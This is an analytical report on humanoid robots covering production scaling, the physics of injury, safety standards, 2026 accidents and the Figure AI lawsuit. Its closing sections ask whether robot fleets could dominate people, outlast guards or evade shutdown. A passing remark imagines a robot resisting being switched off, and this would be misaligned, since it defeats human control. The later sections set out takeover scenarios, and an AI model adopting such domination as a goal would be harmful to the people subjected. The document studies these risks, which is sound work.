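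In the table-tennis contest at the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games, all 12 teams used the same 1.73-metre robot and had less than three months to train it (Zhang and Chen, 2026, *Day 3 of World Humanoid Robot Games highlights speed, agility, stability*). Each robot had about 0.3 seconds to track the ball, predict its path and swing. The teams differed only in their software, so copying the winner's program to the other robots could presumably have made them equally good players overnight.

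Copying works less well as the bodies become more different. Huang and colleagues used the same training method on a second humanoid, 1.36 metres tall, which took 22 seconds to run 100 metres because its motors were smaller. They have not tried the method on robots with a very different build. The T-shirt test suggests that foundation models may transfer more easily. Since October 2026, Physical Intelligence has let customers run its models on their own robots. But it also invites them to upload data and adapt the models first, which suggests that the models still need some extra training for many robots.

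Two robots of the same model also become less alike with use. Training under varied physical conditions gives some protection against these differences. The robots in *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) practised with varied motor response, contact and sensor noise, and the real machine then needed no tuning. A badly worn gearbox could still fall outside the range covered in training. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics research director in Shenzhen, told Zhang and Chen that a robot that runs 100 metres in under ten seconds may not work reliably in a factory for eight hours.

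Local conditions also matter. The sprinter has no cameras and reacts only to its own joints and balance, so it can handle gentle slopes but would need more sensors for stairs. Copying also spreads mistakes. Unlike a flaw in one welder's technique, a flaw in a robot's network appears in every robot that runs it, possibly on the same day.

### How many robots there are

Factories made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, according to Denain and Rivière's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), a report for the research institute Epoch AI. They estimate that output has been doubling every six months. The table gives their figures for humanoids and other robots.

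| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of output, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Denain and Rivière call the growth in humanoids anomalous. Doubling output is easy when the numbers are tiny, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing because the machines can do little useful work. If output kept doubling every six months, it would reach about 75 million humanoids a year in 2031, but Denain and Rivière consider that extrapolation much more speculative than those for other robots.

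One Chinese supplier's sales suggest that the growth continued into 2026. EYOU Robot, which makes complete robot joints, told Global Times that it sold 95,000 of them in China in 2025 and expected to sell more than a million in 2026. It said most of the growth came from entertainment robots. At 20 to 40 joints per humanoid, a million joints would be enough for 25,000 to 50,000 robots, but the company's joints also go into other machines.

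China has two advantages in a race to build more robots. Its suppliers, assemblers and customers sit close together, and a Chinese company in a hurry can build a factory in six to nine months, compared with two years or more in most Western countries. China's Unitree has about 40% of the world market for four-legged robots, and Chinese makers sell basic models for more than 90% less than their American rival Boston Dynamics charges.

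The tightest limit on humanoid production is the supply of reducers, the precision gears in a robot's joints. A typical humanoid needs six reducers of one type and four of another. The world makes about 3 million of the first type and 2 million of the second each year, so either type limits output to about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry buys any. Solving the dexterity problem Brooks raises would lower this limit, because better hands need more reducers. Tesla's Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and Denain and Rivière think that designs like that could triple the number of reducers per robot.

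Denain and Rivière also forecast what would happen if robots suddenly became useful enough to set off a rush of orders at the end of 2027. Sudden demand has sped up factories before. American production of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. But the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, even with wartime money. They conclude that the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million, but that more than 15 million would take unusual luck.

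### Robots that build robots

Those forecasts assume that people run the factories. If robots could do the work, each new robot could help make the next ones, and production would no longer depend on the supply of human workers. Forethought, a research organisation, made this argument in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), and Binder has since estimated how fast such an economy could grow.

Binder uses US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. An aluminium smelter, for example, buys ore, electricity and machinery. From these tables he calculates the fastest rate at which the economy could grow if all its output went into more mines, power stations, factories and robots. Physical output would double about once a year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction time. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths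 of what is produced, and because there is little point in building a factory if nobody is free to work in it.

Robots are a small part of the cost. A $30,000 robot that replaced $30 an hour of human labour around the clock would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, not counting electricity and repairs. Binder says even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would hardly change the growth rate.

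All of this depends on AI that can do any mental work a person can do, including controlling a robot's hands. Binder says current systems are not close to that, and he does not claim to know whether it will arrive in 2030 or 2050. Even with such AI, growth would start slowly, because the world has few autonomous robots and not enough of the machine tools that make them. Electricity supply would take about four years to double for the first time. Binder expects robot production to reach tens of millions a year within a few years of the start.

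Some jobs might be hard to automate. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because everyone whose job had disappeared could move to the remaining tasks. This holds only if they can do those tasks. If the last 5% were skilled work, such as fitting cables inside a robot's hand, the workers would first need training, which would delay growth. Governments could also forbid the whole process, although Binder expects that some country would always be tempted to allow it.

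Doubling is easy to underestimate, so it helps to work through an example. Suppose that the world has 20,000 humanoids and that their number doubles every year:

years to reach a billion = log₂(1,000,000,000 ÷ 20,000) = log₂(50,000) ≈ 15.6

The fleet would reach a billion robots in 7.8 years if it doubled every six months, and in about 31 years if it doubled every two years. Growth would be slower once worn-out robots are subtracted. If factories could double the fleet every year before wear, but the average robot lasted only five years, the fleet would actually double about every 1.4 years and reach a billion in about 22 years.

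Halfway through the 15.6 years, there would be about 4.5 million robots, fewer than one for every thousand people. But building the 640,000 new humanoids needed in the sixth year would already take more reducers than the world now makes. The last doubling would require building 500 million humanoids in one year. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas, so on the same assumptions the final year would take about a thousand such factories.

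## What a strong robot can do to a person within reach

An adult-sized humanoid robot can injure or kill someone standing next to it without any hostile motive, for example by falling over.

### Energy, time and area

The kinetic energy of a moving body is the work that something has to do to stop it:

E = ½mv²

Here m is the mass in kilograms, v is the speed in metres per second and E is the energy in joules. Doubling the speed quadruples the energy. For a robot with an assumed mass of 70 kg, the formula gives these figures:

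| What the robot is doing | Speed | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Walking slowly | 1 m/s | 35 J |
| Falling, so that its centre of mass drops 0.9 m | about 4.2 m/s | about 620 J |
| Sprinting at the average speed of the 8.64-second 100 metres | 11.6 m/s | about 4,700 J |

The energy of a fall is mass × gravity × height, so a robot that topples over delivers nearly 18 times as much energy as one that bumps into someone at a slow walk. A 70 kg person would carry as much energy as the robot in each case, but people are softer than metal, and they usually swerve or put their hands out.

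Energy limits how much damage a collision can do, but the injury also depends on how abruptly the robot stops. The average force is the energy divided by the stopping distance. If thick padding stops the walking robot over 10 cm, stopping takes about a fifth of a second and the force averages 350 newtons. If a hard shell hits bone and the robot stops within 5 mm, stopping takes a hundredth of a second and the force averages 7,000 newtons.

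The contact area matters because it determines how much pressure a given force puts on skin and bone. A force of 350 newtons spread over a padded panel of 100 square centimetres produces a pressure of 3.5 newtons per square centimetre. The same force on a bracket corner of one square centimetre produces 350 newtons per square centimetre, a hundred times as much.

These calculations assume that all the energy goes into one blow. But a person who is free to move is pushed backwards, which softens the impact, and a punch or kick has only part of the robot's mass behind it. A leg with an effective mass of 4 kg moving at 6 m/s carries 72 joules. If a robot presses someone against a wall, though, its motors can keep pushing after the first contact, so even a slow robot could crush them.

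### Why Brooks keeps his distance

The roboticist Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres away from a full-size humanoid while it walks. Most humanoids sense the forces under their feet and correct any tilt by driving their motors hard. If the correction works, the legs push the extra energy into the ground within a few tenths of a second, but if the robot falls, its legs are still moving fast and hit whatever is in the way.

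Many people have stood next to half-size humanoids and felt safe, but Brooks argues that this experience doesn't carry over to bigger machines. Multiplying every length of a robot by s multiplies its mass by s³. A robot twice as tall therefore has eight times the mass, and moving it in the same way takes at least eight times the energy. A leg's strength depends on its cross-section, which grows only by s², so the bigger robot may also need thicker legs, which add more mass.

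Eight is too low for falls. A robot twice as tall also falls twice as far, so the energy grows by s⁴, or 16 times. But manufacturers don't simply enlarge small robots. Unitree's G1, a small humanoid that often appears in shows, is about 1.3 metres tall and weighs about 32 kg, according to the Greek news site Enikos's account of an accident. Enlarged to the 1.74 metres of UBTech's Walker S3, it would weigh about 77 kg, but the Walker S3 weighs 59.3 kg. If each robot's centre of mass is at half its height, a fall releases about 200 joules from the G1 and 500 from the Walker S3. That is 2.5 times as much, a smaller increase than Brooks's argument suggests but still a serious one.

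Staying three metres away from a walking humanoid seems a sensible rule of thumb, since a falling robot can reach as far as its own height and may stumble a step or two first. Brooks says he was once far too close to a Digit, the warehouse robot from Agility Robotics, when it fell, and has not dared to go near a walking one since. He also observes that robot companies' videos rarely show people close to a walking humanoid unless a big table separates them.

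### Accidents in 2026

In a video that spread widely in June 2026, a G1 in a blue clown wig kicks a boy in the stomach during a martial-arts show at a tourist attraction in Xinjiang, China. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral*, citing Shanghai Daily, reports that the boy was not seriously hurt but that his mother complained staff were slow to react. Enikos, drawing on the New York Post, adds that the robot had just spun in a full circle when its leg hit him. It took a few steps back to recover its balance and then continued the show.

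The cause of the kick is unknown. A robot that plays back a fixed routine without checking for people would have kicked the boy and carried on, as this one did. The kick can therefore be explained without the attack that some viewers joked or worried about. If the robot was playing back a routine, the organisers' mistake was to let children stand within reach of the kicks.

A month earlier, a robot at a school sports day in the same region tripped and fell a few seconds into its performance. NDTV reports that it kept throwing kung-fu kicks from the ground while the human performers backed away.

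A third robot, a humanoid, failed during a live demonstration at the World Robot Conference 2026 in Beijing. According to a column in the Indian newspaper Mint, it lost its remote connection, collapsed on its back and thrashed about, and staff had to pin it down before they could switch it off. The column is not a technical investigation and doesn't explain why losing the connection set off the thrashing.

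Calculating an accident rate from the three incidents would require knowing how many hours humanoids spend near people. But all three robots apparently kept moving after something went wrong, two of them on the ground, so staying clear of the initial fall is not always enough to stay safe.

### The Figure AI lawsuit

The most serious claims about a humanoid's strength come from a lawsuit, and no court appears to have ruled on them. Robert Gruendel was head of product safety at Figure AI, a Californian company that hopes to put humanoids in workplaces and homes. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that he sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025, saying it had fired him for raising safety concerns.

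Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* details Gruendel's allegations. He says that when he arrived, the company had no formal safety procedures, no system for reporting incidents and no process for assessing the risks of its robots. Most of his claims concern the Figure 02 model. In July 2025 he measured how hard a robot could hit, and he says it moved at superhuman speed and produced twenty times the force at which people start to feel pain. By his calculation, that was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull.

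He also describes a malfunctioning robot that punched a refrigerator and narrowly missed an employee standing beside it. The blow allegedly left a quarter-inch-deep (6 mm) gash in the stainless-steel door. Gruendel says he tried to get an emergency stop button for the robots that employees worked near, and that the company at first cooperated and then largely dropped the project. He alleges that someone had another safety feature removed because they disliked how it looked.

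Gruendel says that Figure showed investors a thorough safety plan and then weakened it. Thubron, in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*, reports his claim that the company "gutted" the plan the same month it closed a big funding round. Gruendel had warned executives that weakening the plan could look fraudulent.

Kalil reports in *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* that Figure dismissed Gruendel on 2 September 2025. Figure told CNBC that it had dismissed him for poor performance and that his allegations were "falsehoods" it would discredit in court. Gruendel says he had received a $10,000 raise and a note praising his work the day after the impact test. He is asking for damages and a jury trial. Public reporting shows no sign of a judgment, a settlement or a trial date.

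Both sides have money at stake, and outsiders can't easily judge the reason for the dismissal. The impact claim is easier to test, because an independent laboratory could repeat the measurement with the same robot and a dummy. The claim is at least physically plausible. Even at a slow walk, the robot has 35 joules of kinetic energy, which can produce thousands of newtons of force if a hard surface stops it within a few millimetres.

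### How gentle a robot has to be

Engineers already have figures for acceptable contact between people and robots. A collaborative robot is one that works beside people without a fence, and most of them are arms bolted to a table or the floor. In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published limits for them in a document called ISO/TS 15066, and in 2025 it moved this material into its main standard for industrial robots. The limits depend on the part of the body, and there is one limit for trapping and another for a brief impact:

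| Part of the body | Trapping or steady pressure | Brief impact |
|---|---|---|
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N |
| Thighs and knees | 220 N | 440 N |
| Face | 65 N | no permitted value |

ISO sets separate limits on pressure because a small hard edge can hurt even when the total force is low. It based the figures on the point at which contact starts to hurt, so exceeding one doesn't necessarily cause an injury. But the volunteers who helped establish the figures were healthy adults, so they are a poor guide for a robot that shares a kitchen with a toddler or helps a frail person out of bed.

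ISO's method also gives a speed limit. It treats the body as a spring, with a stiffness k of 25,000 newtons per metre for the chest and an effective mass of 40 kg behind it:

maximum speed = F ÷ √(μk)

F is the permitted force, and μ combines the two masses: (robot × person) ÷ (robot + person). For a rigid 70 kg robot and a 40 kg chest, μ is about 25.5 kg. With F at 280 newtons, the maximum speed is about 0.35 m/s, roughly a quarter of normal walking pace. Padding or flexible joints would raise that limit. Even so, a full-size humanoid that walks at a useful speed has to avoid hitting people, because it can't rely on the impact being gentle.

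Capping the force also conflicts with useful work. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* that Agility's newest robot, Digit 5, can repeatedly lift 50 pounds (23 kg). That load weighs about 225 newtons. If a robot lifts a box by pressing its palms against the sides, and the friction coefficient is 0.5, each palm has to push with 225 newtons, well above the limit for trapping someone's chest. Software could allow the full force only when the robot is holding a box, but it would then have to tell boxes from people every time.

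### Softer joints, wheels and better falls

Engineers can also make the joints softer. A spring between the motor and the limb lets the limb give way when it hits something, and the motor's control program can imitate a spring by backing off when it senses resistance. Older versions of Digit had fibreglass springs, but its engineers now get much of the same effect through the controls, according to a comment below Brooks's essay that appears to come from the robot's maker. The software version is easier to build and adjust, but it works only while the sensors and computer do, and it can't react during the first few milliseconds of a hard impact. Neither version makes the robot lighter, so soft joints do little to protect someone if its torso falls on them.

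A robot with a wide, wheeled base and a battery mounted low is less likely to fall. Brooks considers wheeled robots inherently safer because a walking robot can fall on someone merely by losing power. His company sells wheeled robots, but that doesn't change the physics. He expects many future humanoids to have wheels for feet. However, wheels are poorly suited to stairs and rough ground, and a robot that balances on two wheels still falls if its motors stop. A heavy base can also run into people or crush a foot.

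Digit 5 keeps its legs and tries to avoid contact. According to Tangermann, it continuously looks for people with cameras and other sensors, and moves aside, stops or sits down when it detects someone. Sitting reduces the height from which it can fall, so if it then lost power, its fall would have much less energy to hurt anyone. This controlled collapse is probably the most promising of the measures for a robot with legs. But the robot needs enough warning to sit down, as well as working sensors and motors, and it may have neither if it has already tripped.

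Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety, including collision avoidance, soft mechanisms and falls. Fewer dealt with standards or cybersecurity, although even a robot with soft joints is dangerous if an attacker can take control of it.

### Why an off switch is not enough

With most machines, the safe response to trouble is to cut the power. When a factory arm loses power, its brakes clamp the joints and it freezes. A table saw slows to a stop. But a two-legged robot's knees fold and it falls, because its motors have to keep working to hold it up. In free fall, its centre of mass would drop 0.9 metres in about 0.4 seconds, which gives a bystander little time to move.

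Brakes would stop the knees from folding, but a robot that locked its joints in mid-stride would still topple over. Cutting the power during a fall wouldn't help much either. When a reader suggested this to Brooks, he replied that the limbs would keep the energy they already had, "like an axe falling on you". Cutting the power would, however, stop the robot from thrashing once it was on the ground.

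Mint's columnist wants every home robot to have a physical switch that cuts power to its movement without needing Wi-Fi, an app or the robot's cooperation. Such a switch would have helped in Beijing if staff could have reached it. But a switch on the robot's back is hard to press while the robot is kicking, and a remote switch depends on a radio link. Engineers can make the robot stop automatically when the link fails, but if it stops by switching off, it will fall over every time the signal drops.

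A partial solution, used in industrial machines, is to bring the machine to a controlled stop and then cut the power. A humanoid would have to sit down first. It would still need a second, immediate cut-off in case it can't sit down or is already hurting someone, so whoever presses the button may have to choose between letting the robot keep moving and making it fall. These measures are for a faulty robot, and one that tried to prevent people from switching it off would be a separate problem.

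### Standards for robots that balance

The rules for collaborative robots were developed for machines that stay in place when they stop. ISO has therefore started work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively balance to stay upright, whether on legs or wheels. The standard covers workplaces but doesn't extend to family homes.

Humanoid robots may arrive before the safety standards for them. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects them to start working outside fences within 18 months, and warned in October 2026 that the standards were nowhere near ready. He quotes Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit, who thinks humanoids are about a decade behind self-driving cars in collecting and learning from their failures. Cass's company could profit if robot makers tried to catch up, but his argument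 is still good. Polished demonstrations show how a robot behaves in good conditions, and most of the danger comes from rare situations, such as a half-hidden child in bad light.

Brooks predicted in September 2025 that nobody would certify walking humanoids to share space with people until someone built a much safer kind. The commenter from Agility called 24 months a conservative estimate for a robot that could leave its enclosure in a factory. About a year later, Agility unveiled Digit 5, which it advertises as safe to work alongside people. The launch is a weaker test of Brooks's prediction than whether independent certifiers will agree that the robot is safe, and for which workplaces.

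### Musk's promise

When Elon Musk announced Tesla's humanoid in August 2021, he said the company would build it so that people could run away from it and most likely overpower it. The planned robot, later named Optimus, was to be 1.73 metres tall, weigh 57 kg and reach about 8 km/h. At that speed it would have about 140 joules of kinetic energy, and a reasonably fit adult could outrun it.

Tesla showed a 73 kg prototype in 2022. A year later it showed a version that it said was 10 kg lighter and walked 30% faster, but this was still slow. The fastest racing robots from other companies now run at more than five times the top speed Musk planned for Optimus, so nobody could outrun one on a straight track. Their makers did not make Musk's promise, and no law required them to.

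It is less clear whether people could overpower today's humanoids. The staff in Beijing pinned one down, but there were several of them and the robot was lying on its back. A grown man could probably push over a robot that weighs less than he does, especially if the robot wasn't braced. Holding on to its arms would be much harder if Gruendel's figures are roughly right, and the robot wouldn't feel pain.

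The promise would also have prevented few of the accidents described here. The boy in Xinjiang had no reason to run before the kick hit him. The slow, light robot of 2021 would still release about 500 joules if it fell on someone from a standing position.

### Injury without control

Robots were killing people long before humanoids left the laboratory. The first known victim was Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford casting plant in Michigan. In January 1979, he climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts because the automatic system was giving wrong stock readings, and the arm of a one-ton transfer vehicle struck and killed him. The vehicle was far stronger than he was, but killing him gave it no power over Ford or its workers.

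An accident is brief and gives the robot no lasting control over anyone. A robot that deliberately held someone captive, for itself or for a hijacker, would come closer to dominance, but only until its battery ran out or help arrived.

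## Whether bodily strength gives power over others

Bodily strength alone has rarely let one person rule others for long. Even a very strong man has to sleep, a weaker man with a knife can kill him, and his neighbours can gang up on him. A single humanoid robot avoids some of these limits, but could avoid most of the others only as part of a large fleet.

### Why the strongest man does not rule

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes considered what life would be like without a government. In the chapter *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, he first claims that people are roughly equal. He admits that some are plainly stronger than others, but says that "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by plotting in secret or by joining with others in the same danger.

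Rough equality between people keeps any one person from ruling by muscle, but Hobbes thought it also led to deadly fighting. When everyone has some hope of winning, two people who want the same thing become enemies, and a man who would happily live in peace has reason to master his neighbours before they become a threat. Hobbes thought only a common power strong enough to frighten everybody could stop the fighting.

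The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the same fact to explain why every society needs certain rules. In *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he argues that nobody is powerful enough to subdue others for long without help, since "even the strongest must sleep at times". Almost everyone therefore gains from a system in which people don't attack one another. Rough equality also makes punishment possible, because the people who keep the rules can usually overpower the few who break them.

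Hart stresses that some men might have been "immensely stronger than others and better able to dispense with rest". Such men would have much to gain from aggression and little from restraint. If there were enough of them, no police force could control them. The weak would have to submit on the best terms they could get and live under the strong men's "protection", while rival strong men occasionally went to war. Hart thought relations between states already looked something like this.

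His description of these men fits humanoid robots better in how little rest they need than in how strong they are. A machine that wins a heavyweight title by lifting 16 kg is not vastly stronger than people.

### Creatures too weak to resist

In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagines rational creatures living among people but so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist or make anyone regret provoking them. He thinks people would have a duty of humanity to treat these creatures gently, but no duties of justice toward them. The creatures would keep their possessions only as long as people let them.

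Hume argues that rules of justice exist because they are useful. A farmer and his neighbour both do better if they leave each other's crops alone, partly because either could retaliate. Someone who had no reason to fear retaliation would gain nothing from such a rule.

Hume's argument is hard to accept as an account of what the strong owe the weak, because babies can't resist the strong and most people think babies have rights. It works better as a prediction of how the strong will tend to behave when nobody can stop them. But robots' greater strength alone would not put people in the position of Hume's creatures, who are weaker in mind as well as body. People could still bargain, plot and make weapons.

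Hume's real examples are less clear-cut than his imaginary one, because the strong may act as if others can't resist when they still can. He says that Europeans' sense of superiority over Native Americans "tempted us to imagine" a gap as wide as the one between people and animals, and that Europeans then dropped the restraints of justice and even of humanity.

He also says that men, when united, have enough bodily force to keep women in a kind of slavery, but that women can usually use their charm to escape it. This was optimistic, since English law did not let married women keep their own earnings until 1870. The law kept wives dependent regardless of how strong their husbands were.

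According to Hart, a group can hold others down in this way even though its members are no stronger than their victims. Some people have to accept the rules willingly, or nobody would enforce them. But a disciplined group with enough willing members can keep a much larger one in permanent inferiority, as slave-owning societies did, if the larger group can't organise.

### How small societies deal with bullies

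The American anthropologist Christopher Boehm asked why small traditional communities often have no real boss. Chimpanzees, gorillas, and human kingdoms and states have clear hierarchies, but the adult men in these communities of a few dozen to a few hundred people tend to live as political equals. Earlier explanations relied mainly on circumstances. Nomads can't pile up much wealth, for instance, and the membership of their bands keeps changing.

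In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (1993), Boehm argued that people keep things equal on purpose. He surveyed reports on 48 societies and found that followers act together to control anyone who becomes too bossy. They start with criticism and ridicule, then stop obeying, and in extreme cases kill the person. Boehm called this arrangement a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the followers dominate their leaders.

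P2P Foundation reprints the article's examples of killings, which come from several continents. The !Kung of southern Africa may execute "extremely aggressive men". The Yaruro of South America killed a chief who had made his own deals with outsiders. In Australia, the Iliaura got rid of a quarrelsome man by handing him over to another group's vengeance party, though they apparently feared his magic rather than his strength. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, a man with a grievance can kill an aggressor by stealth, at little risk to himself.

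These are other anthropologists' reports, and they can't show how often bullies went unpunished. Boehm left out some doubtful cases, such as the killing of suspected sorcerers in New Guinea. He also noted that a community can easily kill a would-be ruler only if he has no bodyguards or loyal police. Where families feud, the killers may also have to fear his relatives. Boehm later wrote that other scholars resisted his interpretation at first but came to accept it widely.

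An alliance formed to stop bullies can start bullying others itself. The primatologist Richard Wrangham (2021), who broadly supports Boehm, thinks that for about 300,000 years alliances of adult men have held the power of life and death over everyone else in their groups, and have used it to advance their own interests.

Weapons make stealth and alliances more effective, because pulling a trigger or releasing an arrow takes much less strength than winning a fist fight. Size matters in unarmed combat, and *Human Male Body Size Predicts Increased Knockout Power* supports the view that bigger men hit harder. People also seem to perceive armed opponents as bigger. Fessler, Holbrook and Snyder (2012), in *Weapons Make the Man (Larger)*, argue that the mind combines everything that makes an opponent dangerous, including his weapons and allies, into a single impression of his size and strength.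 Their work concerns how dangerous people look, so it can't show how far a weapon offsets a difference in strength, and the Hadza are better evidence on that.

### Why people look up to strong men

Strong men do gain some influence, apparently because other people choose to give it to them. Medical Xpress' *Want to be seen as a leader?* (2016) describes several experiments that the psychologist Aaron Lukaszewski and colleagues published that year. They measured men's chest and arm strength and photographed each man from the knees up in a white vest. Then they told groups of men and women that a consulting firm had just hired the men in the photographs, and asked how much they admired each one and whether he would make a good leader. The groups rated the stronger men higher.

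Strong men might be better looking, so the researchers also collected ratings of attractiveness to separate the two effects. In another experiment, they used Photoshop to swap the heads of weak and strong men. People rated the weak men as higher in status when their heads were on strong bodies. In a third experiment, the researchers made the men look taller or shorter, and people rated the taller men as stronger and as better leaders. Strength made little difference to how people rated women.

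Strong men who looked likely to be aggressive towards their own group received less status than strong men who looked gentler. Lukaszewski argues in Oklahoma State University's *5 Reasons Physically Formidable Men Rule the World* (2016) that leaders have to break up quarrels and punish cheats, which is less risky for someone others would rather not fight. The group gives him status in return and can band together to remove him if he misuses his position.

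These experiments measured first impressions of strangers in photographs, not whether people would obey those strangers for years. Cameron Anderson, who worked on the study, said strength was an advantage but "not make or break", because behaviour could outweigh it. A related study measured the strength of men among the Tsimane', who hunt and farm in the Bolivian Amazon. Stronger men tended to show more of the sociable traits linked to leadership, such as extroversion, but so did more educated men.

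Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss (2020), in *Psychological foundations of human status allocation*, tested whether people respect others for being useful or for being dangerous. In 14 countries, 2,751 people rated how 240 traits, acts and events would affect someone's status. These included being physically strong, doing charity work and being nasty to others. The researchers then asked 515 Americans how much each item showed that a person was able to help others, willing to help them, able to harm them, or willing to harm them.

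The ability to help, the willingness to help, the ability to harm and the willingness to harm each went with higher status when the researchers looked at them separately. But many dangerous people are also useful, for example in defending the group. When the researchers compared all four qualities at once, the ability and willingness to help still had clear effects, between 0.28 and 0.60 on a scale where 1 would mean that status rose in step with the quality. The ability to harm had an effect of only 0.11 for men and no reliable effect for women, and the willingness to harm had no reliable effect for either.

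The study relied on opinions about short descriptions, and only Americans judged what each item revealed about a person. It also measured status, which people give willingly. Dominance doesn't depend on anyone's good opinion, so a kidnapper can dominate a hostage who gives him no status. In *Dominance in Humans*, Zeng and colleagues describe a continuing dispute over whether intimidation still wins people rank, as it does among other great apes, or matters very little.

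In *On Government*, Hume observes that almost every government on record began with usurpation or conquest. But conquerors relied on armies, which win through numbers, weapons and discipline even if their soldiers are no stronger than the people they defeat.

Strength may also affect how strong people behave. Sell, Hone and Pound (2012), in *The Importance of Physical Strength to Human Males*, review evidence that better fighters feel entitled to better treatment and get angry more easily. They attribute this to competition between men over many generations. Robots have no such ancestry, so the evidence does not directly support the similar assumption in *R.U.R.* and Asimov's stories that superior robots would resent people.

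### Which limits apply to robots

A strong man faces five main limits on what he can do with his strength, and they apply to robots to different degrees:

| Limit on a strong man | One robot | Many robots |
|---|---|---|
| He has to sleep | Needs no sleep but has to charge | Can charge in turns |
| He fears pain and death | Feels neither | Feel neither |
| A weaker person can kill him | Someone can shoot it, trip it or switch it off | People can disable some, but the rest carry on |
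| Other people can gang up on him | People easily outnumber it | Could match people's numbers and share information instantly |
| He needs other people's work | Needs power, repairs and parts | Need them too, unless machines can supply them |

Of the limits that disappear with the very first robot, fear is the clearest. Hobbes put the fear of death first among the passions that make people want peace. A threat stops most people, but a robot that has no fear of being destroyed will carry on until someone physically stops it. Hart wrote that rules of mutual restraint would be impossible among devils ready to destroy others whatever the harm to themselves. A robot could behave this way without malice, simply because nobody programmed it to avoid damage. While it has an owner, though, the law can still threaten the owner with a fine or prison.

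Sleep turns out to matter less than it first appears. The share of time a robot can spend on guard is:

share on guard = running time ÷ (running time + charging time)

UBTech claims its newest robot runs for eight hours. If charging takes two hours (an assumed figure), the robot could guard a prisoner for eight hours in every ten, leaving two in which the prisoner could try to escape. Two robots that charged at different times could keep watch continuously.

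Two people can also take turns sleeping, and rulers have long had guards. But human guards may change sides, so a ruler has to pay, persuade or frighten them. Robots running copies of one program don't need any of that, although a fault or a hijacker could turn them all against the ruler at once. This difference probably matters more than the need for sleep.

A single robot is still easy to defeat if people are prepared for it. Guns work on robots, and so do some methods that would not work on a person, such as changing the software or jamming the radio link. Robots can watch for danger all night, which makes Hobbes's secret plot harder to carry out. But a plotter who works for the electricity company could cut off the power they need to recharge without going near them.

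A formula that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War gives some idea of what numbers are worth. Two sides are evenly matched when:

a × A² = b × B²

For one robot to fight ten people evenly, it would have to put people out of action at 100 times the rate at which each person puts robots out of action. Against a hundred people, its rate would have to be 10,000 times as high as each person's. But if a hundred robots fought a hundred people, the robots would win with even a slight individual advantage.

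The formula assumes that everyone can attack at once, as they can with guns. In a narrow corridor where people had to attack one at a time, a robot ten times as effective as each person would be a match for ten of them. The formula also assumes that both sides keep fighting, but ten frightened people might well run away from one robot. It is a rough guide, but it shows why a lone robot needs an enormous advantage over each person, while a large fleet may need only a slight one.

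Robots would need large numbers because their opponents would be organised too. Foragers have to arrange an alliance each time someone becomes a threat, but a modern state already has police and soldiers with weapons, radios and a chain of command. Many national armies outnumber the roughly 16,000 humanoids made in 2025. Sharing information over a network would help the robots act together, as long as nobody cut it.

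Even a very large fleet of robots needs electricity and spare parts, but the people who supply them would not necessarily have power over it. Slave owners depended on slaves for nearly all their food and still dominated them. Workers gain power from being needed only if enough of them can refuse to work at the same time. A fleet that could stop technicians from organising might force them to keep it running, at least until they found a way to sabotage it.

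### Power that nobody uses

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that one person can dominate another without ever interfering with him. He discusses a slave whose master is kind and leaves him alone. The master could still start interfering at any time, and nobody would stop him. The slave therefore lives by his master's permission, much like Hume's defenceless creatures, and has good reason to keep his master happy.

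On Pettit's account, someone dominates you to the extent that they can interfere in your choices without your having any control over it. So if a man tells his robot to keep him out of the drinks cupboard until morning, the robot doesn't dominate him by refusing to open the door at midnight, because he controls that interference.

Suppose a frail woman lives with a robot strong enough to lift her out of bed, and its maker can change its behaviour overnight with a software update. The company has never abused this ability. Pettit's test is what would happen if it tried. She has some control over the company's power if she can refuse updates, switch the robot off, call a neighbour and take the company to court, but very little if the robot stops working without updates, nobody else can lift her and the contract allows any change the company likes.

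In this case the company would dominate her, with the robot as its tool. A relative with the robot's password might do the same.

A robot's strength makes its maker's power over people more serious, because the maker could use the robot to hold someone down, which it couldn't do with a television. But if a woman can't get up alone, a robot that refuses to lift her has almost as much power over her as one that pins her to the bed. Much of this power comes from her dependence, so a weaker machine that controlled her door locks or medicine could have it too.

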